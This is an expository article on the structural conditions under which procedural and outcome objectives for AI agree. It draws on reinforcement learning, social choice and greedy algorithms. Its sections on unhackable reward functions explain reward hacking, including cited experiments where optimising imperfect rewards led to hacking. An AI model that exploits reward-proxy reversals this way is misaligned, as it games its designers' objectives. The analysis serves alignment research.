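# Structural conditions under which procedural and outcome-based AI objectives agree

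## What does it mean for a procedural objective and an outcome objective to conflict?

A *procedural objective* is a standard for how an agent acts, such as whether it tells the truth, follows approved steps or respects people's claims. An *outcome objective* is a standard only for the results of the agent's actions. *Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) illustrates the difference with an example in which Peter asks his AI assistant to book a restaurant table for his wedding anniversary. The assistant gets him the table, but it may have done so by bribing the staff or threatening the shift manager. Baum therefore separates outcome alignment, which concerns the result, from execution alignment, which concerns how the assistant achieves it. Different people may also have the standing to judge each one, such as Peter for the booking and perhaps society at large for the threats.

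The same split appears elsewhere in AI development. Developers can reward a model that solves mathematical problems for a correct final answer or for each sound step, which researchers call process supervision. They may forbid a model to lie, even though a lie would leave everybody better off in some conversations. When they train one model on many people's judgements, they also have to combine those judgements, and can look for a rule that treats people fairly or for the model that does people the most good.

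The two objectives need not conflict in any of these cases. Economists, computer scientists and social choice theorists (who study how groups turn many preferences into one decision) have found exact conditions under which following the right procedure does not worsen the results.

### Policies, rewards and the price of procedure

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state that may depend partly on chance. A *policy*, π, is a rule that specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the return of a single run as the sum of its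 rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and usually makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return.

In their small example, a household robot earns 1 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. Its policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, and cleaning the attic and the kitchen has a value of 4.

A reward function can score steps as easily as results, so the formula for J does not settle which kind of objective it expresses. Below, J always stands for outcome value: the rewards attach to results such as a clean kitchen. A procedural constraint is then a set C of permitted policies inside the larger set Π of all the policies the agent could follow. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the same device when they treat a task as a "set of acceptable policies".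 The *price of procedure* is the outcome value that the constraint puts out of reach:

price of procedure = (largest J(π) for π in Π) − (largest J(π) for π in C)

Restricting the agent to C never raises the best attainable value, because every policy in C is also in Π. If the owner bars the robot from the bedroom, that value falls from 6 to 4, a loss of 2. Barring it from a room that nobody needs cleaned causes no loss. The loss also depends on what the agent can do. It can grow when the agent discovers a plan that breaks the rule, and shrink when it discovers one that keeps the rule. Where a procedural objective scores policies instead of permitting or forbidding them, C is the set of policies with the highest score.

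The *marginal value* of an item is how much it adds to J, given the items already there. The kitchen's marginal value to the robot's owner is 3 whatever else is clean, whereas a second smoke alarm in a room usually adds less than the first did. Where results affect several people, J is often *welfare*, the sum of their utilities (numbers for how well off each of them is). A result is *Pareto efficient* if nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. This is a weaker requirement than maximizing welfare, and it doesn't involve adding up utilities across people.

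### Three grades of agreement

Suppose an agent has four plans. Plan W is deceptive and worth 10, plan X is honest and worth 9, plan Y is honest and worth 6, and plan Z is deceptive and worth 2. The procedural objective permits only honest plans. The best plan is W and the best permitted plan is X, so requiring honesty lowers the value the agent can achieve by 1. Small changes to these numbers produce three different kinds of agreement.

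*Zero price* means that at least one permitted policy achieves the highest possible outcome value. *Guarantee* means that every permitted policy does. *No reversals* means that the procedural score and the outcome value never rank two policies in opposite orders, although the policies may be tied on one measure but not the other. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions with this property unhackable.

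| Case | W (deceptive) | X (honest) | Y (honest) | Z (deceptive) | Price | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 10 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | None |
| W falls to 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | Zero price |
| W falls to 8, then Y rises to 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 | Zero price, guarantee, no reversals |
| W falls to 5 instead | 5 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | Zero price, no reversals |

With W at 8, an agent that looks for the best honest plan loses nothing. An agent that is honest but otherwise careless may still choose Y and fall 3 short. An honest agent is therefore sure to lose nothing only if it also optimises the outcome within the rules. Under a guarantee, nobody has to look at outcomes, which makes guarantees attractive when outcomes are hard to measure.

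If there are no reversals, restricting the choice to permitted policies does not worsen the best achievable outcome. If it did, every best policy would be forbidden, and each would beat every permitted policy on outcomes while losing to it on procedure, which is a reversal. When the procedural objective only classifies policies as permitted or forbidden, a guarantee also rules out reversals, because every permitted policy is already best and no forbidden policy can beat it.

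This last connection no longer holds with finer scores. If an auditor scores honesty from 0 to 3 in the third row of the table, both honest plans get 3, W gets 0 for an outright lie, and Z gets 1 for a milder one. The highest-scoring plans are still the best plans, so the guarantee holds. But an agent that moves from W to Z becomes more honest while its outcome value drops from 8 to 2.

This matters because, as Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, it is often impossible to find the optimal policy in complex environments. A reward function must then also correctly rank the imperfect policies that the learning algorithm might produce. A designer who expects training to stop short of the optimum has reason to want no reversals, and a guarantee about perfect compliance is of limited use to them.

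Each grade can hold for a single problem or for every problem in a class. In the second row of the table, honesty loses no value because W happens to be worth 8. If W is worth 10 again, honesty loses value again. Agreement is *structural* when it follows from a property shared by every problem in a class, and a limit on which problems may occur is a *domain restriction*. A very simple restriction is that for every deceptive plan, the agent has an honest plan worth at least as much. Honesty then loses no value in any problem of the class, whatever the numbers. This restriction is of little help, since it nearly assumes the conclusion. A useful theorem starts from a condition that someone could check without first knowing the best policy.

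Even when the two kinds of objective can be made to agree on each problem separately, there may also be no single objective that works for all of them. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may be expressible by some reward function in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. Skalse and Abate have a similar result for instructions about what an agent must remain able to do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". A designer with complete knowledge of one environment can list the states from which return is possible and write a reward accordingly, but no single reward works in every environment unless the instruction does not really depend on the environment.

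### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice

Political philosophers considered a version of this question long before it arose in machine learning. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1971, revised 1999) distinguishes three relations between a fair procedure and a fair result.

*Perfect procedural justice* has an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. For example, several people who want to divide a cake equally can have one person cut it and take the last piece. If four people share the cake and the cutter makes pieces of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the cutter ends up with 10. The smallest of four pieces can never exceed 25 per cent, so a cutter who wants as much cake as possible cuts equally. This guarantee is structural because the argument works for any cake and any number of people. It also has a domain restriction, since Rawls assumes that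 the cutter can cut equally and wants as large a piece as possible. A cutter who wanted less cake might cut unequally.

People may also value parts of the cake differently. The *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* entry *Procedural justice* (2015) explains that cutting and choosing ensures that each of two people gets at least half by their own estimation. In one example, the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. The cutter likes both equally, and the chooser puts 80 per cent of the cake's value in the chocolate. A cut between the flavours leaves the cutter with 0.5 and the chooser with 0.8, for a welfare of 1.3. A cut straight across both flavours leaves each with 0.5, for a welfare of 1.0. Both cuts give each person at least half, and the cutter has no reason to prefer either. But the cut across the flavours is not Pareto efficient, because the chooser could have had more without leaving the cutter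 with less. So the same procedure can agree with one outcome objective and fall short of another.

A criminal trial is Rawls's example of *imperfect procedural justice*. The court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence, but no feasible procedure is sure to meet this independent standard. Not every wrongful verdict is due to the procedural rules. Suppose that courts would decide 95 cases in 100 correctly if they could use any evidence, and 92 correctly under rules against coerced confessions. The rules then account for 3 of the 8 errors. The other 5 come from the limits of what anybody can find out, and dropping the rules would not remove them. When an AI system follows its procedure and still gets things wrong, the errors may likewise come from the procedure or from the limits of what the system can find out.

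*Pure procedural justice* has no standard for a fair outcome independent of the procedure. If people make a series of fair bets, voluntarily and without cheating, the final distribution of money is fair whatever it is. Rawls adds that people must actually carry out the procedure. Almost any distribution could have come about through fair bets, so that possibility alone does not make a distribution fair. The price of procedure is undefined here because there is no J independent of the procedure to measure a loss against.

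This last case is relevant to the fair aggregation of preferences. Some writers propose aligning AI systems with norms that emerge from a fair process of public deliberation. Baum notes that it is unclear whether such a process is meant to approximate moral truth or replace it as the aim. If the process is meant to approximate moral truth, it is an imperfect procedure, and one can ask how often it errs. If public justifiability is itself the aim, anyone who objects that the process produced the wrong norms has to identify a flaw in the process.

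Rawls also compares justice with Pareto efficiency and finds that they agree in a fully just society but can conflict in an unjust one. Under his difference principle, inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off group. Once a society fully satisfies the principle, nobody can gain without that group losing, so the arrangement is efficient. In an unjust society, however, the principle may require changes that make some of the better-off worse off. A rule that allowed only changes that improve everyone's prospects would forbid these, but Rawls accepts them because he puts justice before efficiency.

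### Can a utility function absorb the procedure?

One objection to the whole distinction is that, if honesty matters, the designer can count a lie as a bad result. If we subtract 5 from the value of each deceptive plan in the original example, the values become 5, 9, 6 and −3. The honest plan X is now best, so requiring honesty no longer lowers the best achievable value, and the conflict seems to have come only from how the outcomes were scored.

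Moral philosophers call this move consequentializing. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe for it, which is to take whatever features of an action are relevant under a moral theory and build them into the consequences. A broken promise then counts as a bad consequence, and if the theory bans promise-breaking absolutely, no amount of other good can outweigh it. Douglas Portmore, in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible moral theory can be recast in this way. This works because "outcome" here means the entire world that results from an act, including the act itself.

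Brown doubts that every theory has a consequentialist counterpart. A theory on which every available act is wrong has none, because some available outcome is always at least as good as the others. A theory that gives different people different aims also has none, because Brown's definition of consequentialism requires everyone to promote the same good.

Ordinary reward functions are even more restrictive because they are *Markov*, meaning that the reward depends only on the present state and action. Skalse and Abate prove that a set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that keep to a list of allowed actions in each state. Given such a list, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the rest makes exactly these policies optimal. The converse holds because the best actions in each state are the same for every optimal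 policy, so any mixture of optimal policies' choices is also optimal.

"Never lie" can pass this test, but "always go in the same direction" and some rules of fairness cannot. For example, a loan officer may be required to treat two similar applicants alike, either by approving both or by refusing both. If the state does not record the earlier decision, any Markov reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes it optimal to approve one applicant and refuse the other. Many procedural constraints have the form "maximise one score, provided that another reaches a threshold". Skalse and Abate also show that no single Markov reward ranks policies this way, unless the two scores rank policies alike or the threshold makes no difference.

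Any rule can be written as a utility function if the state includes the whole history or if utility is defined over complete histories. *After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient that argues for building AI agents around practices instead of goals, accepts this and uses a different test. It defines an agent as consequentialist if the agent's utility for a complete course of the world changes little depending on whether the agent performed the act in question, with everything else about that course held constant.

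In the example, the test compares W, the deceptive plan, with an honest plan that leads to exactly the same results. An outcome objective gives both plans about 10. The doctored utility gives the honest plan 10 and W 5, and since the results are the same, this difference comes from the procedural objective. Rewriting the utility also does not recover the value lost through honesty, because the agent still picks X, whose results are worth 9 when 10 was possible.

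The line is a matter of degree, because acts have effects and it is rarely possible to change an act while holding everything else constant. If customers discover the deception in plan W and take their business elsewhere, the lost trade is a result and belongs in J. If that loss is 2, W was worth 8 all along, and being honest does not lower J. A designer who instead subtracts 2 because lying is wrong gets the same ranking of plans, but has assumed that honesty and good results agree rather than finding this by counting the lost customers.

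## Is conflict between procedure and outcome the normal case?

Impossibility theorems from social choice, welfare economics and reinforcement learning show that procedural and outcome objectives cannot always agree. Each proof constructs a case of conflict, so the theorems establish that conflict occurs somewhere within a range of cases, but not how often. It matters a lot to a designer how wide that range must be before it is certain to include a conflict.

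### Two readers and one book

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) showed that even very little personal liberty can conflict with Pareto efficiency. Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, whom later writers call the Prude and the Lewd. The Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the Lewd read it. The Lewd would most like the Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. The argument uses only these rankings, but the illustrative utilities below let us calculate a price of procedure.

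| | Nobody reads | The Prude reads | The Lewd reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude's utility | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Lewd's utility | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Welfare | 4 | 7 | 3 |

A liberal rule lets each of two men, the Prude and the Lewd, decide whether he himself reads a book. The Prude would rather not read it, so the rule ranks "nobody reads" above "the Prude reads". The Lewd would rather read it than leave it unread, so the rule ranks "the Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". If both men exercise these rights, the Lewd reads the book. But both would prefer the Prude to read it, so a rule that also respects unanimous preferences must rank "the Prude reads" above "the Lewd reads". The three rankings form a circle, so every option has another ranked above it. Respecting the rights produces a welfare of 3 when 7 was possible, and leaves both men worse off than they could have been.

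The general theorem states that no rule can satisfy both the weak Pareto principle and minimal liberalism if it can pick a best option from any finite set of options, whatever preferences people have. The weak Pareto principle requires the rule to rank one option above another if everybody strictly prefers the first. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each decide, by their own preference, how at least one pair of options is ranked.

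To prove this, suppose that the first person has the right to decide between a and b, and the second between c and d. The first person ranks the options d, a, b, c from best to worst, and the second ranks them b, c, d, a. The first person therefore chooses a over b, and the second chooses c over d. Both people prefer b to c and d to a. So a ranks above b, b above c, c above d, and d above a, which leaves no best option. If the two pairs have an option in common, the argument about the book applies instead.

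Economists debated the result for decades, and *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) traces exchanges from 1971 to 1996. One proposed solution is for the men to trade. If the Prude promises to read the book and the Lewd promises to leave it alone, the Prude's utility rises from 0 to 3 and the Lewd's from 3 to 4. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, builds this idea into the social ranking by giving people rights they can waive. The Prude has a right not to read, but may waive it if the Lewd would otherwise read the book. How "the Prude reads" ranks against "nobody reads" then depends on whether the Lewd could read the book. If it is in a language he cannot learn, the Prude has no reason to waive his right. Chang accepts that a third option can affect the ranking in this way, but minimal liberalism does not, because it gives the Prude the final say over the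 pair whatever else is available.

The agreement would also be hard to enforce. Once the Lewd has given up the book, the Prude does better by leaving it unread (4) than by reading it (3), and the Lewd ends up with his worst result. Somebody would have to check that the Prude was reading, which seems to conflict with the aim of protecting private choices.

Another solution is to exclude preferences about other people's private choices. Suppose the Prude cares only about not reading the book himself, and the Lewd cares only about reading it himself. If the Lewd reads it, both get what they want. More generally, if people care only about their own private choices and are free to make them, everyone gets their favourite result. No other result could give anybody more, so this one is Pareto efficient and maximises welfare. This domain restriction on preferences makes the agreement between procedure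 and outcome a guarantee in the sense defined earlier.

It matters whether people lack such meddlesome preferences or the rule merely ignores them. If the rule ignores them, both men in the original example would still rather the Prude read the book. The conflict disappears only because J now counts just private satisfactions. Anyone who thinks J should include all preferences still counts a loss of 4.

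Some ideas of liberty also fit poorly with a domain restriction. One is republican freedom, which is roughly the absence of anybody's power to interfere at will. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that republicans cannot easily escape the paradox by restricting the domain. Neighbours who happen to have no wish to interfere may still have the power to do so.

### Fairness as an independent value

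The conflict over the book arises only for certain combinations of preferences. A theorem in welfare economics shows a similar conflict with everyone's preferences held fixed. Kaplow and Shavell published the theorem in 2001 in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* and defended it in a 2004 paper with the same title. A method of assessing policies is *welfarist* if it depends only on people's utilities. According to the theorem, any non-welfarist method that satisfies a continuity condition will sometimes rank one state of the world above another that everyone prefers.

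One of their examples is the principle that the punishment should fit the crime. Suppose two legal regimes, A and B, each leave both members of a two-person society with a utility of 50. Punishments always fit the crime in A and never do in B. A planner adds up the utilities and awards 10 extra points for fitting punishments, so A scores 110 and B scores 100. Now give both people in B a little more of some good that everyone wants, raising each person's utility by 2. B's score rises to 104, still below A's 110, so the planner chooses A even though both people would be better off in B.

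The general proof follows the same steps. If a social score F is not welfarist, there are two states, x and x′, that give everyone the same utility but have different scores, say F(x) > F(x′). Let x″ be the same as x′ except that everyone has a little more of the good. Everyone strictly prefers x″ to x. But F changes continuously with the amount of the good, so if the extra amount is small enough, F(x) is still greater than F(x″).

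The proof assumes that F assigns a number to every complete description of the world, that F is continuous in at least one good that everyone wants, and that the possible states include x, x′ and x″. It holds even if no society ever has to choose between x and x″.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment with the same title, accepted the result for a society with one fixed set of utility functions. They objected that social choice theorists use "welfarism" for a stronger condition, under which the same ranking of utility levels must apply whatever utility functions people have. For example, one policy might give Ann a utility of 6 and Ben 2, while another gives Ann 3 and Ben 4. A planner gives double weight to whoever has worked harder over their lifetime. If that is Ann, the first policy wins by 14 to 10. If it is Ben, the second wins by 11 to 10. The utilities are the same in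 both cases, so the choice depends on who worked harder. Yet once the weights are fixed, the planner never rejects a policy that everyone prefers. Ruling out this kind of method takes further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence, which roughly means that the ranking of two options cannot depend on information about other options.

Kaplow and Shavell agreed but replied that the point was irrelevant to their purpose. They were criticising fairness principles that make decisions within a single society depend on more than utilities. Someone who believes that punishments should fit crimes is not satisfied if each society considers only utilities and facts about fairness only explain why societies weigh those utilities differently.

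The reply succeeds against principles of that sort, and the theorem holds for any objective that continuously trades fairness against welfare within one society. But procedure can matter without this conflict, as the weighting example shows. A fair process can decide in advance how much each person's utility counts, and the resulting objective will still respect unanimous preferences.

Another way is to give up continuity. Chang notes that a planner can use fairness as a tiebreaker. In the example, the planner would prefer A to B while both give everyone 50, but would switch to B if it made everyone even slightly better off. In a stronger version, fairness overrides welfare unless everyone prefers to waive it. Kaplow and Shavell object that the tiniest saving in administrative costs could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that this happens only when everyone wants it to,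 so fairness is not overridden if even one person prefers the fair option.

In *A note on welfarist versus non-welfarist social welfare function*, the economist Zhiyong An (2023) challenges the theorem even for a single society. His model contains a non-welfarist function that can be rewritten in the same form as a welfarist one, and he concludes that non-welfarist methods can obey the Pareto principle. This challenges the proof's starting point, a pair of states with equal utilities and different scores. For example, if one could always calculate the number of lies in a society from people's utilities, two states with equal utilities would have the same number of lies. A penalty for lying would then be a function of utilities.

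### Reward functions without reversals

In reinforcement learning, the corresponding question is whether one reward function can replace another without ever reversing its ranking of two policies. Skalse and colleagues call such a pair *unhackable* and set aside two easy cases that always qualify. The two functions may be *equivalent*, meaning they rank all policies identically, or one may be *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

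Other unhackable pairs exist if the agent has only a few policies. Suppose the household robot's owner values each of the three rooms at 1, but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. Then no set of rooms earns the robot more reward than another set while being worth less to the owner. But if the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the attic is worth 1 to the owner and the other two rooms are worth 2 together.

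Even the reward for two rooms fails once the robot can act at random. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, its expected reward is 0.9 and its expected value to the owner is 1.9. If it cleans only the attic, its reward rises to 1 but its value to the owner falls to 1.

The theorem generalises this example. If a set of policies contains an open set, as the set of all policies does, then any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on the whole set are also equivalent on it. A set of policies is open if any sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives a policy that is also in the set.

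The proof uses a policy's visit counts, which are the expected discounted numbers of times that it takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so value is a linear function of visit counts. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function then has one fixed direction in which value increases fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, a small step from a policy inside the open set can raise one value while lowering the other. There are no such reversals only if the directions are the same, in which case the two functions rank all policies identically.

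Considering only good policies does not help, because the policies within a small margin of the optimum also contain an open set. So do the policies that almost always choose the same action in each state.

The theorem rules out only one of the three grades of agreement. In the earlier case, two honest plans are worth 9 each and two deceptive plans are worth 8 and 2. An agent that is equally likely to choose an honest plan or the worse deceptive one is honest half the time and has an expected value of 5.5. An agent that chooses an honest plan with probability 0.4 and the better deceptive plan otherwise is less honest but has a higher expected value, 8.4, which is a reversal. However, every fully honest policy is still worth 9, so full honesty sacrifices no value and guarantees the best outcome.

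A ban on any chance of deception also avoids reversals in this case. The theorem does not apply to such a ban, because a policy becomes forbidden as soon as its probability of lying rises above zero, whereas its value under a reward function changes gradually with that probability. Chang's tiebreaker avoids the Pareto conflict through a similar discontinuity.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that, for finite sets of policies, any reward function has another that is non-trivial, not equivalent to it and unhackable with respect to it. Their theorem required only two policies with different visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this is not enough and that the policies' visit counts must also not all lie on one line. For example, suppose there are only two policies, A and B, and the first reward function ranks A above B. Any non-trivial second function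 either ranks them the same way, which makes it equivalent, or ranks B above A, which makes the pair hackable.

With three policies, a new reward function can differ from the old one without reversing any preference or becoming trivial. Suppose the robot can clean exactly one room, and the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 2 and 3. The owner can gradually lower the kitchen's reward. When it reaches 2, the kitchen ties with the bedroom and both still beat the attic. The new reward function is no longer equivalent to the old one, but no preference reverses until the kitchen's reward falls below 2. If the policies' visit counts all lay on one line, every pair of policies would tie at once, and the reward function would become trivial.

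*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result about open sets to world models, which are an agent's models of how its actions change the environment. A model is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The earlier proof does not carry over, because a policy's value isn't linear in the model's probabilities. The new proof instead uses the fact that value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. It shows that two non-trivial value functions must rank all policies alike if no small change of policy within an open set raises one and lowers the other. Any two that are not equivalent therefore rank some pair of policies in opposite orders in any policy set that contains an open set. The theorem about rewards is a special case of this result. A designer can therefore specify exactly the right outcome objective and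 still get reversals if the agent plans with a slightly inaccurate model.

The result for finite sets does not extend from rewards to models. The paper gives an example with three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so no interesting unexploitable pair exists. The models do no harm in that example, but it shows that the conditions sufficient for rewards are not sufficient for models. The paper leaves open which conditions would be sufficient.

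It does obtain a guarantee by disregarding small reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states after any action. A reversal counts only if the model and the real environment each prefer their favoured policy by more than ε. No such reversal occurs if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

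If ε is 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model that misplaces at most 1 per cent of the probability is then safe for a horizon of 11 steps, and one that misplaces at most 0.01 per cent is safe for 101.

### Where agreement can come from

None of these theorems shows how often an agent will meet a conflict. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that training would almost never uncover. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes would earn little reward for solving climate change instead, even though that would be worth a great deal, but it is very unlikely to do so. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards by hand and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition, under which a reward that correlates with the true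 one is hackable only if its optimal policy does worse on the true reward than a reference policy, such as typical human driving.

The theorems show what a designer has to change to be sure of agreement. Sen's proof assumes that people may have any preferences, including preferences about what others read. Kaplow and Shavell's proof requires states that differ in fairness but not in anyone's utility. The theorem about rewards assumes an agent that can make every small adjustment to some policy. Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, both about voting, assume that voters may rank the options in any order. Procedure and outcome may agree where such cases cannot occur.

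Restricting the set of policies helps only if it excludes reversals, where the two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Near-optimal policies are a much smaller set than all policies, but reversals still occur among them. A finite set of policies allows some pairs of reward functions to be unhackable but doesn't guarantee it for any particular pair, as the reward for cleaning only the attic shows.

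A designer who cannot restrict the cases can value the procedure solely for its effects. A planner who favours proportionate punishment only because it deters crime gives the same score to any two regimes with the same utilities, so Kaplow and Shavell's proof does not apply. But that planner will also abandon proportionate punishment wherever it stops making people better off. Someone who thinks fairness should count even then needs to restrict the cases or give fairness a weaker role, as Chang's waivable rights do.

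## When does choosing the best next step produce the best overall result?

An agent choosing a set of items, such as sensors to install or tasks to complete, can add them one at a time, always taking the permitted item that adds the most value at that point. Computer scientists call this the *greedy algorithm*. It is easy to enforce as a procedural objective, since a supervisor only has to compare each pick with the alternatives. The outcome objective J is the value of the complete set. Mathematicians know exactly which domain restrictions make the two objectives agree. Under those restrictions, a greedy agent is guaranteed to reach a best set, however it breaks ties.

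### Fixed values and matroids

Suppose the household robot has time to clean any two rooms, and the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 2 and the kitchen 3. A greedy robot cleans the kitchen and then the bedroom for a total of 5, the most any pair is worth. Now suppose the robot has two hours, the kitchen takes both hours, the other rooms take one hour each, and the attic is worth 2. A greedy robot cleans the kitchen for 3 and runs out of time, although the attic and the bedroom together are worth 4.

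The limit of two rooms is a matroid and the limit of two hours is not. A family of permitted sets is a *matroid* if it meets three conditions:

- The empty set is permitted.
- Every subset of a permitted set is permitted.
- If A and B are permitted and A has more items than B, then B can take in some item of A that it lacks and still be permitted (the *exchange property*).

Under the two-hour limit, the attic and the bedroom together form a larger permitted set than the kitchen alone, but adding either room to the kitchen would take three hours. Examples of matroids include a separate limit on the number of items from each category, and the rule that the links chosen in a network must not form a loop.

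For families that meet the first two conditions, the Rado–Edmonds theorem states that greedy choice is optimal for every assignment of non-negative values if and only if the family is a matroid. The proof that the exchange property is enough compares the greedy agent's picks with the items of any other permitted set, both listed in descending order of value. Suppose position k is the first at which the other set's item is worth more. The other set's first k items form a permitted set larger than the agent's first k − 1 picks, so by the exchange property the agent could have added one of them. That item is worth more than the agent's k-th pick, which contradicts the greedy rule. The greedy list is therefore at least as good at every position.

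If the exchange property fails, there is a permitted set A and a smaller permitted set B to which no further item from A can be added. Suppose each item in B is worth slightly more than 1, each other item in A is worth 1, and everything else is worth 0. The greedy agent takes all of B and then can add nothing else of value, but A is worth more because it has more items.

*A Formal Analysis of Algorithms for Matroids and Greedoids* (Abdulaziz, Ammer and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that also limits how much value a greedy agent can lose outside matroids. Within any collection of items, some permitted selections cannot take another item from that collection. The collection's ratio is the size of the smallest such selection divided by the size of the largest, and q is the lowest ratio over all collections. A greedy agent always obtains at least a fraction q of the best possible value, and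 for some assignments of values to items it obtains exactly that fraction. Under the two-hour limit, q is 1/2, because the kitchen alone fills the time that two other rooms could fill. If the kitchen is worth 2.1 and the other rooms 2 each, the greedy robot gets 2.1 out of a possible 4. Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof, has checked the result.

Some procedures break the rule about subsets because later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an engineer who extends a network outward from one office can lay a link only from a place that is already connected. *Greedoids* allow such dependence but keep the exchange property. In a greedoid, greedy choice finds the best complete selection, whatever values the items have, exactly when a stronger exchange property holds. If B is a complete selection, A is a partial selection inside it, and x is an item outside B that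 could have come next after A, then B must contain an item that could also have come next after A and that x can replace in B. Networks that grow from one starting point have this property, so greedy choice works for them.

### When diminishing returns are not enough

The Rado–Edmonds theorem assumes that an item's value does not depend on what the agent has already chosen. This is often unrealistic. *An Algorithm for the Assignment Game Beyond Additive Valuations* (Balkanski, En and Faenza, 2026) gives the example of a technology firm that values two software engineers together at less than the sum of their separate values, because their skills overlap.

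Let v(S) be the value of a set S. The function v is *submodular* if an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. In symbols, if S is a subset of T and x is not in T, then

v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {x}) − v(T).

Coverage is a standard example. A new sensor watches less additional ground when other sensors already watch part of its area.

Greedy choice can be suboptimal under diminishing returns, even though waiting never makes an item more valuable. The first valuation below is an example.

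| | a | b | c | a and b | a and c | b and c | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First valuation | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Second valuation | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

In the first valuation, item a adds 5 on its own, 3 if the agent already has either b or c, and nothing if it has both. Item b adds 4 on its own or after c, 2 after a, and 1 after both. Item c adds the same amounts as b, with the roles of b and c swapped. The valuation is submodular because no item adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. But a greedy agent limited to two items takes a and then b or c, for a total of 7, while the best pair, b and c, is worth 8.

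With no limit and no costs, the greedy agent would take all three items and get the best possible result. With costs, it can fall short again, even without a limit. If each item costs 2.5, the agent takes item a for a net gain of 2.5 and then stops, because b or c would now add only 2, which is less than its cost. Taking b and c instead would have given a net gain of 3.

In the second valuation, b and c together are worth only 6. Greedy choice is then optimal with a limit of two items, because it reaches 7, the most that any pair is worth. It is also optimal when each item costs 2.5, because it takes a alone and no other choice does better.

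### Gross substitutes

The second valuation has a property called *gross substitutes*, which the first lacks. Kelso and Crawford introduced it in 1982 to study how firms hire workers when salaries adjust, and economists use it to prove that certain markets have an equilibrium. It means that if a buyer's best purchase is S and some prices then rise, the buyer still has a best purchase that includes every item in S whose price has not changed.

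In the first valuation, a buyer who faces a price of 2.5 for each item wants b and c. If the price of c rises to 3.5, that pair gives a net gain of 2, and the buyer switches to a alone for 2.5. The buyer drops b even though its price hasn't changed, because much of b's appeal depended on having c.

*Gross Substitutability*, Paes Leme's survey of the theory, gives several equivalent definitions of gross substitutes. By one of them, a valuation satisfies gross substitutes if and only if greedy choice finds a best purchase at all prices. A greedy buyer adds the item with the largest value net of price at each step and stops when no item offers a gain.

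Another definition requires that, at all prices, any set the buyer cannot improve by adding, removing or swapping a single item is a best set. The first valuation fails this test when each item costs 2.5. A buyer who holds only a has a net value of 2.5. Adding b lowers it to 2, swapping a for b lowers it to 1.5, and removing a lowers it to 0. The buyer therefore stays with a, although b and c together would be better.

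In discrete mathematics, a valuation v is *M♮-concave* (read "em natural") if, for any two sets X and Y and any item in X but not in Y, you can move that item to Y, either by itself or in exchange for one item that only Y has, without lowering v(X) + v(Y). In the first valuation, let X contain b and c and let Y contain a, so that the total is 13. Moving b to Y lowers the total to 11, and so does swapping b for a, so this valuation is not M♮-concave. Researchers took at least a decade to connect this concept with gross substitutes, according to *Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (Paes Leme and Wong, 2015).

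The definition that is easiest to check by hand adds a *triple condition* to submodularity. With three items, there are three ways to set one item against the other two. Add the value of the single item to the value of the pair in each case. The highest total must occur at least twice:

| | a + (b and c) | b + (a and c) | c + (a and b) | Triple condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First valuation | 5 + 8 = 13 | 4 + 7 = 11 | 4 + 7 = 11 | Fails |
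| Second valuation | 5 + 6 = 11 | 4 + 7 = 11 | 4 + 7 = 11 | Holds |

If there are more items, every group of three must pass this test, using the amounts they add to whatever the agent has already chosen.

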